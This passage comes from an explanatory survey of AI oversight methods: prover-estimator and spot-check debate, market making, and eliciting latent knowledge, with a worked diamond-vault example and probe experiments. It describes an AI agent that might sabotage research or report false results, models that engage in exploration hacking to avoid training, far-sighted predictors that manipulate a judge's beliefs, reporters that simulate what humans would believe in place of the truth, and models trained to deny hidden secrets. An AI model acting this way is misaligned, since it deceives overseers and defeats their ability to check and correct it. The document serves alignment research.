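Together these results bound the prover's errors in a Stackelberg game, where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. If the two completeness conditions each fail on at most a fraction ε of questions, then in every approximate equilibrium the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. This bound is an average over the questions used in training, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular question.

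The players can be only approximately optimal, but the tolerance is very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096 of the final stake. To keep errors below 5%, both players have to be within about 0.0000024 of their best possible reward, and training noise could easily hide a difference that small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a developer needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, or about a thousand here. Picking subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate would require far more, about 12⁵ (250,000) with twelve subclaims per round.

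The estimator's computing needs are a more serious obstacle. Its proven size is proportional to

q · 2³�q · n · d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question, and it may consult the prover at every step of its computation. The exponential factor arises because the estimator has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, of which there are 1,024 for ten subclaims. Each further subclaim makes the estimator more than eight times as large. For the twelve drug studies the exponential factor alone is about 69 billion, and for ninety studies it would be around 10⁸¹. Votes among many studies are therefore the wrong way to get stability. Three studies that all agree give ρ = 1.5 and a factor of only 512, if such evidence exists.

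The theorem also doesn't provide a way to build the estimator. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and adjusts them whenever the prover has a test that can distinguish them from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so a suitable estimator exists, but carrying out the procedure requires knowing the correct answers. In practice, developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces an equally good estimator.

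### Spot checks in place of bets

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that covers the same class of problems without stated probabilities. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and answers each one. A challenger then computes ρ from the rule and those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues from there until a human judges the last subclaim.

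In the drug example, suppose the claim is false but the prover says that eight of the twelve studies support it. At least two of those eight answers must be wrong, so a random pick among the eight finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. Over five levels, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. The challenger needs to understand the structure of the argument but not which studies are sound.

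Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, while the one in prover-estimator debate holds only on average and requires the estimator to adapt to a particular prover. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to check an argument whose best split has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels. So the bets don't extend debate to harder problems than random checks can handle, and both protocols rely on stability. A proof with a hundred essential steps at each of five levels would need about ten billion judgements. They suggest leaving such claims to machine-checked proofs and using debate for looser,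 evidence-based ones.

### From the theorems to a trained model

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else must be true before a developer can rely on the protocol. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. The developer has to show that debate training reached an approximate equilibrium, that the agent is mostly correct at that equilibrium, that continued training keeps it mostly correct during use, and that the remaining errors are too few to do serious damage.

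The sketch has the least evidence for its equilibrium claim. Algorithms can solve small Stackelberg games efficiently when every strategy fits in a table, but this is little evidence about neural networks trained by gradient descent. A model might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. The theorems' incentives no longer describe such a model, because it is not simply maximising its score. One test they propose for equilibrium is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the players were already near equilibrium. They know of no robust way to rule out exploration hacking.

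Human judgement is the other weak point. The protocol is supposed to give roughly the result that people would reach if they judged every branch of the argument. Their random mistakes should average out, but the protocol inherits any systematic ones. Irving, who helped design the protocol, notes that human bias can make this full judgement unsafe even before training is considered. Developers could check human verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but people may be biased in other ways on questions whose answers nobody knows.

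A prover might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim could look right to a person who sees only that one, even though together they don't support the conclusion. The earlier rules dealt with this by letting a debater question an old copy of its opponent, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot support a strong safety argument of this kind.

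Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first full attempt to train language models with the protocol. They had two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, debate questions about long reading passages, while larger models judged the subclaims. They trained the estimator with the Brier score in every iteration and updated the prover only in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover, as the theory requires. The debates did not lead to truthful reasoning. Instead, the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Even before training, some of the estimator's apparently perfect Brier scores came from replies that contained no valid probability.

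Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the equilibrium and what gradient training can find, not just from the model's small size. A one-billion-parameter model is a poor basis for that conclusion, since it may be unable to split a claim sensibly or estimate ten related probabilities. The experiment also replaced the prover's bets with the Brier score and labelled subclaims, so it didn't test the protocol's own incentive for the estimator. Debate is meant for questions where such labels don't exist.

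## Market making: predicting what a person will finally believe

Prover-estimator debate ends with a human judging one small claim. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) instead trains a model to forecast what a human judge will think of the whole question once no further argument would change their mind. The model's reward depends on the judge's opinion, as a debater's does, but the model earns it by predicting that opinion rather than changing it. A second model, which the developer discards after training, persuades the judge.

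### A predictor and an arguer

The basic version handles yes-or-no questions. It needs a predictor, an arguer and a human judge.

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and states a probability pₜ as its forecast of the judge's final opinion.
2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes the argument that it expects to move the next prediction furthest, in either direction.
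3. The developer adds the argument to the transcript and returns to the first step, until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The judge reads the transcript and states a final probability j that the answer is yes.

For each round, the predictor receives

j ln pₜ + (1 − j) ln(1 − pₜ),

which is the log score averaged over a yes with probability j and a no with probability 1 − j. The arguer receives |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the distance that its argument moved the prediction. In the last round the judge's own j can stand in for the next prediction. Hubinger writes both payments as losses, with the signs reversed.

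Suppose the question is whether a town's new water filter removes lead, and the predictor is only partly trained. The table uses invented numbers, with 0.80 as the judge's final probability.

| Round | Prediction | Argument | Next prediction | Arguer's score | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | A test found lead in the filtered water | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 0.25 | The tester took the sample upstream of the filter | 0.80 | 0.55 | −1.17 |
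| 3 | 0.80 | The filter is expensive | 0.80 (the judge) | 0 | −0.50 |

The best possible score in any round was −0.50, for predicting 0.80. Training therefore pushes up the opening prediction of 0.60 and, more strongly, the second prediction of 0.25, because the predictor should have expected the rebuttal. Once it expects the rebuttal, the lead test no longer moves its prediction, and the arguer gets no reward for citing the test. A fully trained predictor would predict 0.80 before any argument is made, so the developer can deploy it alone.

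Market making takes its name from an analogy with a trader who can change the probability of an event before the market pays out. If the price is 0.60, a trader who buys "yes" shares and then raises the probability to 0.90 makes 50% on average. One who buys "no" shares and lowers it to 0.30 makes 75%. The price is stable only when no profitable manipulation remains. In market making, the manipulations are arguments and the event is the judge's verdict. Hanson's market scoring rule pays a trader only for moving the price towards the outcome, whereas Hubinger's arguer gets the same reward for an argument even if the next argument overturns it.

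For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability distribution over everything the judge might write. It updates this distribution after each argument, and the arguer's reward is larger the worse the old distribution predicts the new one. Hubinger expects this to come closer than debate to the judge's considered opinion, because a debate presents the best case for only two answers.

### An honest forecast of an opinion

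A predictor that is unsure of the judge's final belief, j, maximizes its expected log score by reporting the average j it expects, because the score is linear in j. A prediction of 0.5 could therefore mean that the judge will remain undecided, or that the judge is equally likely to finish at 0.05 and at 0.95.

The judge's final opinion can be false. Suppose the filter does remove lead, but the arguer can make a plausible false claim about its chemistry that leaves the judge at 0.10, and no rebuttal would change the judge's mind. Even if the predictor has learned that the filter works, its expected score is −0.33 for reporting 0.10 and −4.15 for reporting 0.99. Its best report is therefore 0.10, which is an honest forecast of the judge's opinion but is wrong about the filter. The true-outcome assumption fails here just as it does in debate, and the scheme needs the further premise that every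 persuasive falsehood has a more persuasive rebuttal. Hubinger acknowledged that false arguments might win, and he was not sure that the predictor's answers would be good even if training produced exactly the predictor he intended.

His partial remedy is cross-examination. The developer attaches to each argument a copy of the arguer that wrote it, and the arguer in the next round can question that copy or inspect its internal computations. Exposing a lie moves the prediction, so the arguer is rewarded for doing it. This could catch an arguer that knew its claim about the chemistry was false, but not one that believed the claim.

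A commenter, Ofer, pointed out that the first argument could also persuade the judge to change sides and ignore the rest of the transcript. Later arguments would then have no effect, and the procedure would treat the manipulated opinion as settled. Ofer added that debate has the same problem.

Some opinions take too long to settle. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still argue about. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point, which may be close to arbitrary. Hubinger intended to stop only when the predictions had converged. But he could not say what a predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it saw in training, and he guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive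 model. He offered market making as a good target for training but did not have a way to reach it.

### Why both models must be myopic

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* had earlier proposed a similar payment. In her proposal, a buyer of information can verify each piece of evidence but can't trust the informant to show all of it. The informant is paid each time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. The informant's most profitable strategy must then leave the buyer with the right conclusion, because otherwise the informant could earn one more payment by showing the remaining evidence. The buyer could save money by refusing to admit a change of mind, so Grace suggests that they commit in advance to act on, or bet on, whatever opinion they officially hold when the period ends.

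According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano eventually judged the scheme unworkable because a far-sighted informant would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose a buyer starts at a probability of 0.4 and takes each piece of evidence at face value. The informant has ten pieces that each double the odds and ten that each halve them.

| Order of evidence | Rounds | Changes of mind | Total movement |
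|---|---|---|---|
| All ten for, then all ten against | 2 | 2 | 1.20 |
| One for, one against, and so on | 20 | 20 | 3.43 |

Both orders leave the buyer at 0.4, but alternating earns ten times as much under Grace's payment and nearly three times as much under Hubinger's. Alternating earns more because it keeps the probability near one half, where each piece of evidence moves it most. Under Hubinger's payment, breaking one move into smaller moves in the same direction earns nothing extra. A myopic arguer, which considers only the current round, would present all ten favourable pieces at once, since that moves the prediction furthest in a single step. A far-sighted arguer would prolong the process, and if the developer stopped it after five rounds, the judge would be at 0.57, on the wrong side of one half.

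A far-sighted predictor poses a different danger because its predictions affect which arguments the arguer chooses, and so what the judge ends up believing. As with other forecasts that influence events, the predictor can expect a better score if the outcome is more certain. The best score it can expect is −0.69 if the judge finishes at 0.50 and −0.06 if the judge finishes at 0.99. Suppose an honest opening prediction would leave the judge at 0.50, while an opening prediction of 0.05 would provoke an argument that leaves the judge at 0.99. The false opening scores −2.97 in the first round, but the predictor's total over five rounds is −3.19, compared with −3.47 for honesty.

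Even a predictor that ignores later rounds can, through its prediction, affect the outcome that determines its score. Hubinger therefore wants it to behave like the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Hubinger does not count the need for myopia against market making, because most alternatives also need some form of it. In debate, for example, a model must not sacrifice one debate to gain in later ones, and it is hard to tell whether a model that plans several moves ahead stops planning at the end of the debate. Market making needs models that do not plan beyond the current step, so an inspector would only have to detect whether multi-step planning exists. Hubinger thinks this is considerably easier than measuring how far the planning extends. He proposes asking the predictor what the judge would conclude about each model's myopia after examining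 the model's internals, and adding the answer to the training objective. This check would have to begin before the predictor became deceptive, since a deceptive predictor could give a false answer about its own myopia.

### Letting arguments quote the predictor

In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that market making can't settle questions as hard as those debate can. A debate judge has to recognize the better of two arguments, whereas a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone and can't treat an opponent's failure to object as evidence for a claim. Shah compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to the smaller class NP.

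His example, like Demski's for debate, was a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. By repeatedly halving the list, debaters can settle the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe a claimed sum for half the list, so the transcript would need all 1,023 additions.

Hubinger replied that arguments could quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. If the list is 3, 5, 2 and 7, the arguer can say that the total is 17 because the predictor gives 8 for the first half and 9 for the second. The judge accepts only arguments of this form or, for a list with one number, the number itself. An arguer can expose a wrong prediction for a single number by stating that number. If the predictions for all shorter lists are right, an arguer can expose a wrong prediction for a longer list by adding the predictions for its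 halves. So the only predictor that no arguer can exploit is one that immediately gives the right total for a list of any length.

He extended this reasoning in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Assuming an optimal predictor and a judge that is a program whose running time grows only moderately with the length of the question, market making can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The judge learns the result of a very long computation by accepting arguments about one step at a time, each of which quotes the predictor's answers about the step before. Nobody could read a record of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a number of at most 31 digits is enough to identify any one of them. If arguments may also include tamper-proof references to texts too long for the judge to read, market making can settle any yes-or-no problem that some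 program is guaranteed to answer eventually. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), lists PSPACE for ordinary debate and NEXP, a class at least as large as EXP, for debate with cross-examination.

These proofs show that an optimal predictor would give the right answers, but not that the judge could verify them. One commenter concluded that if no physical machine can efficiently solve the hardest problems in these classes, no real predictor can be optimal on them, so safety arguments that assume an optimal predictor don't cover any system a developer could build.

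Shah's own worry was that, during training, the arguer could cite a nonsensical answer from the predictor to a question the judge can't check. A judge who trusts the predictor on such questions would reward that answer as though it were correct. Another commenter noted that errors would accumulate. If each of the 1,023 additions has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.003%. The answer consistent with the predictor's other answers would then usually be wrong. Hubinger's guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite training data.

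Two wrong answers may also support each other. Shah imagined a predictor that says 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2. The arguer can defend either answer by quoting the other, and if the equations were much longer, the judge could check the algebra without noticing that the result was false. This can't happen with the list of numbers, because every argument refers to a shorter list. Hubinger thought that, in principle, the judge could insist on a similar order for any question a computer can answer. Shah doubted that a real person could do this, although he thought some other argument might always break the circle in practice. In a debate, an opponent can point out a short circle because the transcript shows the whole chain of support.

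### A market that never settles

Shah also questioned whether the predictions would converge. They will keep moving if, for every possible answer, the arguer could say something that makes the judge give a different one. Suppose the judge is estimating the total of 100 numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. The arguer could claim to have sampled two at random, got 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. If this moves the judge even slightly, the arguer has a reason to say it. Hubinger expected a further argument to undo the effect, but Shah replied that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit in the transcript.

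His main example was a row of coins. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 coins show heads, the transcript has room for ten arguments, and the judge can look at only one coin at a time. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting each unseen coin as half a head. If the arguer reveals a random coin in each round, the judge will on average see seven heads and three tails, for a final estimate of 7 + 990/2 = 502. The predictor's best opening forecast is therefore about 502, even though the true number is 700 and both models can see every coin. Each head then raises the forecast by about 0.3 and each tail lowers it by about 0.7, so the arguer gains about 0.42 per round on average.

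Hubinger called this arguer non-myopic, but Shah disagreed because it profits at every step. They disagreed about what a myopic arguer takes as given. Hubinger meant one that chooses the best argument against the predictor as it currently stands, ignoring how its own habits shaped the way the predictor learned to forecast. If the predictor already forecast 700 and would not change that forecast, revealing coins would earn the arguer nothing.

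Shah asked how anyone would train such an arguer. Hubinger answered that an algorithm that rewards each step separately would at least not discourage this kind of myopia. Guaranteeing myopia would take further constraints, such as inspecting the model's internals, and it was unknown whether those would work. Shah thought the scheme fails at this point. He guessed that the predictor would not converge to the truth even with unlimited data, whereas he believed one could prove that debate does, because it is a zero-sum game.

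Myopia alone would not fix the coin example. If the arguer stayed silent, the judge would say 500, and the log score would train the predictor to say 500 too. The predictor learns to say 700 only if the judge accepts its answers about smaller groups of coins as evidence. As Shah pointed out, a suitable strategy for the judge exists, but it is unreasonable to assume that people would find one for every question they might ask.

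### Language models in the two roles

The first attempts to run the procedure did not train any models. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that open-weight language models could play the roles, but left out the reinforcement learning.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) prompted two copies of the same model to act as predictor and arguer. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the arguer tried to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The tests covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two sets of moral judgements (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the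 predictor's first answer to its last.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while the smallest Qwen model's scores barely changed. Most of Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, though never by more than 3.5 points. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate produced the larger improvement over its own starting point.

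This is evidence that some models give better answers after hearing objections, which matters for the scheme because the predictor has to learn from arguments. Neither model received a reward, so the experiment did not test the scheme's incentives, including the log score and the need for myopia. There was also no separate judge, so the predictor was revising its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's. Some of the improvement may come from having several attempts, since the baseline was a single answer. The stopping rule could also treat a predictor as settled when it moves from 0.45 to 0.55, even though its answer has changed.

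### Paying only for information that holds up

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalize market making from forecasts to any decision. They begin with a problem with paying for information according to how useful it looks when it arrives. Suppose a person gives an event a probability of 0.1. A striking claim would raise this to 0.4, but the claim with its proper context would raise it only to 0.2. If the person judges value by the expected improvement in their log score, the claim alone appears to be worth 0.31 and the claim with its context 0.04, so a seller paid on this basis leaves out the context.

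In the marginal value mechanism, copies of a model add information one after another, and the developer records what the person would decide after each contribution. At the end, the person uses everything they have heard to estimate how good each of those decisions was. Each copy's reward is the estimated improvement from its contribution, minus a penalty for the resources used to produce it. For a yes-or-no forecast with the log score and no penalty, this is Hanson's market scoring rule with the person's final opinion as the outcome.

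In the water-filter example, the misleading lead test, which earned 0.35 under Hubinger's payment, would lose 0.57 here because it moved the forecast away from the final opinion. The rebuttal would earn 0.67. The intermediate scores cancel, so splitting the information into more steps would increase the total payment only if it changed the first forecast or the final opinion. The copies could still gain as a group by agreeing on what to tell the person. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no limit on the number of copies so that a newcomer can always profit by exposing such an agreement.

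They prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably overturn, and the others stay silent. Among the contributions that would survive, the first copy chooses the one that looks most valuable on its own. The proof assumes a person who reasons perfectly from shared background beliefs and interprets each statement as something the model chose to say. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a bad argument persuades someone and no good reply does.

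Even for such a person, the mechanism can suppress the truth. Suppose the right decision is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and a correct piece of information points to it. A misleading reply that costs little to produce would reverse the decision. The evidence that answers this reply costs 100 to produce. No copy will spend 100 to defend the correct information, so the first copy never offers it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much the person can lose from such silence, and they expect it to depend on the cost of defending a correct claim.

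## Eliciting latent knowledge when the human labels can be wrong

Debate and market making use a person's considered opinion in place of the true outcome. A developer could also skip the arguments, have people label a set of cases, and score a model's answers against the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, asks what such training produces when people mislabel some cases or cannot label the hardest ones. It considers a model that already has the right information, where the difficulty is training the model to report that information when nobody can check the answer.

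### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look perfect.

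To predict that footage, the predictor must somehow represent the picture and the missing diamond. This is latent knowledge because it shapes the prediction but is not visible in it. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenarios that people understand and hope it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

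Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the room into an answer. If the predictor represents the diamond as gone, the answer is no.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. If the fake would fool that person, the answer is yes.

To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The translator computes the human's variable "where the diamond is" from the predictor's variables. The simulator takes only the footage and actions from the predictor and runs the human's reasoning on them.

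### Why the score favours the human simulator

A proper scoring rule cannot make the translator win. The argument has four steps:

1. The overseer scores the report against the human label, because nobody observes the truth in the hard cases.
2. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is the probability that the label says yes, given everything the reporter can use.
3. Where the labels are right, this is also the probability that the diamond is there, so the two reporters earn the same score.
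4. Where people are wrong and the reporter can tell that they will be, the two probabilities differ, and the simulator's earns the higher score.

Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a fake diamond fools them in 10. Both reporters are certain of their answers. In those 10 cases the translator reports 0, the label is 1, and the Brier score is −1. The translator averages −0.01, while the simulator scores a perfect 0. The log score penalizes the translator more. A translator that keeps its reports between 0.001 and 0.999 would average about −0.07, and one that reports exactly 0 in those 10 cases would score minus infinity.

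An average of 0.01 may look small, but all of it comes from the cases that matter most to the overseer.

Random labeling errors do much less harm. If the 10 errors came from people pressing the wrong button, no reporter could predict them, and the best report would be 0.99 or 0.01 instead of 1 or 0.

| Wrong labels among 1,000 | Direct translator | Best prediction of the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
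| 10 random slips | −0.0100 | −0.0099 |
| 10 predictable mistakes | −0.0100 | 0 |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem for each half of the argument, about agents that earn the highest possible reward however conditions change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between such agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, an engineer may label every training program correctly but miss a subtle bug in a later one. The second theorem shows that this bad result is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also doesn't cover methods that select agents based on how they work inside.

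Christiano and colleagues accepted that their goal in some sense requires labels with no systematic errors, but they thought the tie in step 3 was the harder problem because they could see several ways to deal with errors. An AI critic could point out how a person might be mistaken, so that the person could leave doubtful cases unlabelled. A reporter that learns from only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The overseer could also penalize an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. This would avoid penalizing arbitrary differences in human labels, but it would lose much of what a scoring rule provides. For example, if the diamond turns out to be safe, a person may not be able to say that a forecast of 10% was clearly worse than one of 90%.

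### Labels from better-informed people

One reply is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Trusted people could operate the vault, try to fool others, and then label what really happened. If they stage 50 convincing thefts among 1,000 cases, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer averages −0.05 and the translator scores 0.

But a third reporter also scores 0. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits the ninth, while an observer happens to check three others and sees nothing wrong. The third reporter could match every label by simulating a tireless person who checks all 100, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

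AI assistants could help people understand more, perhaps through debate. Christiano and colleagues assume that such assistants are honest and work well, and still find a counterexample. Training a neural network may be a far more efficient way to discover facts than any process that leaves people understanding them. A model that explains why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. With limited compute, then, the vault system could learn facts that the best-assisted person does not know, and a reporter could simulate that person. If people instead adopted whichever model of the world predicts best, that model might have no variable for "diamond", and they would no longer know how to label anything except the footage.

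*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model on labels from a range of oversight levels, with the quality of the oversight given in each case, and then prompting it at deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. A proper score can train the model to predict the labels at each level it has seen. There are no labels for the ideal level, so the model's answers there depend on how it extrapolates.

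### Penalties on how the reporter works

If the translator can at best tie the simulator when only answers are scored, the developer can also penalize some other property and maximize the average score minus that penalty. With 10 predictable mistakes in 1,000 labels, the simulator's penalty would have to exceed the translator's by more than 0.01 for the translator to score higher. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels here, so in their setting any larger penalty for the simulator would be enough.

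A penalty on complexity may stop favoring the translator over the simulator as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but its size depends only on the human. The translator only has to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor, but it may have to grow with the predictor to do so. If the predictor represents a room atom by atom, "how many people are here?" becomes a very complicated function of its variables, and at some predictor size the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

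Penalizing computation time is more likely to favor the translator over the simulator. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to repeat the inference from the footage for each question. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that imitating a person's reasoning takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

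"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for reading late stages of the predictor's computation. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. One that simulates human judgment has to wait for the finished footage, since a fake screen might later rip and reveal the thief. The penalty fails if a careful thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled, but what will happen to the diamond is not. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either one would report what people will believe, which is wrong if the thief then steals the diamond.

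### Checking answers against each other

The simulator's answers may look fine individually but odd together. In one worked example, a thief will take the diamond unless the system stops the theft. The system can repeatedly read one memory location, which helps to corrupt the camera. When it does, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence. People notice the action but don't understand it, and put both chances at 1%. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time, while people would expect it about 2% of the time.

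| When the system keeps reading that memory location | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | about 6% |

When the camera shows a diamond, the simulator splits probability equally between the two explanations a person would consider. Either explanation alone accounts for the image, so the two almost never occur together. An overseer who collects many answers could detect this strange pattern and penalize it.

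However, a reporter could learn to disguise the pattern by predicting which correlations the check looks for and adjusting its answers to remove them. Most of that computation depends on the human's reasoning, not on the size of the predictor. With a large enough predictor, faking consistency might therefore take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

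The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related proposal from a contest for solutions. The proposal compares two worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera, and rewards a reporter whose answers differ between them. The human simulator must give the same answer for both. However, a reporter could earn the reward without being honest by changing its answer in response to any hidden difference, relevant or not.

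### Contrast-consistent search

Consistency can also be the only training signal. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) without using labels.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no.
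2. Run the model on both and record its activations. Subtract the average over all the "yes" statements from one set and the average over all the "no" statements from the other, so that the final word itself gives little away.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call the results p₊ for the "yes" statement and p₋ for the "no" statement.
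4. Choose the probe that minimizes the average of (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is a Brier loss with the outcome replaced by one minus the probability of the opposite statement. It penalizes the incoherence that de Finetti's opponent profits from, where the prices of "rain" and "no rain" don't add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss on this term, so the second term adds a loss of 0.25 in that case. If the probe assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.2 to its opposite, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04.

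The second term also removes a proper score's incentive for honesty. A consistent probe that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, while one that outputs 1 and 0 has no loss, whatever the model believes. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but gives no reason to trust its probabilities. The loss also doesn't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, and they sketched a way to decide without labels.

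On ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. The most relevant test added wrongly answered questions to the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still in the model when its answers got worse.

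*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, both terms of the loss are zero if p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. In the vault, "a person would believe the diamond is safe" therefore satisfies the test as well as "the diamond is safe" does. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

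"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" trained probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, using prompts about film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to chance, while many of them identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict that opinion, which is worryingly close to what the human simulator does.

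Later methods without labels have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its algorithm on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as "better". With Llama 70B, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model linked the sun to quality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that prominent features other than truth misled every method it studied, including methods that train on easy questions and test on hard ones. Combining several predictors only partly helped.

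### Models that hide what they know

Researchers need models whose secrets they already know to measure how much hidden knowledge a method recovers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows a coded instruction in its prompt, and one responds as if the user were a particular gender. All three deny their secret when asked. The researchers then used a smaller model to guess each secret with the help of various techniques.

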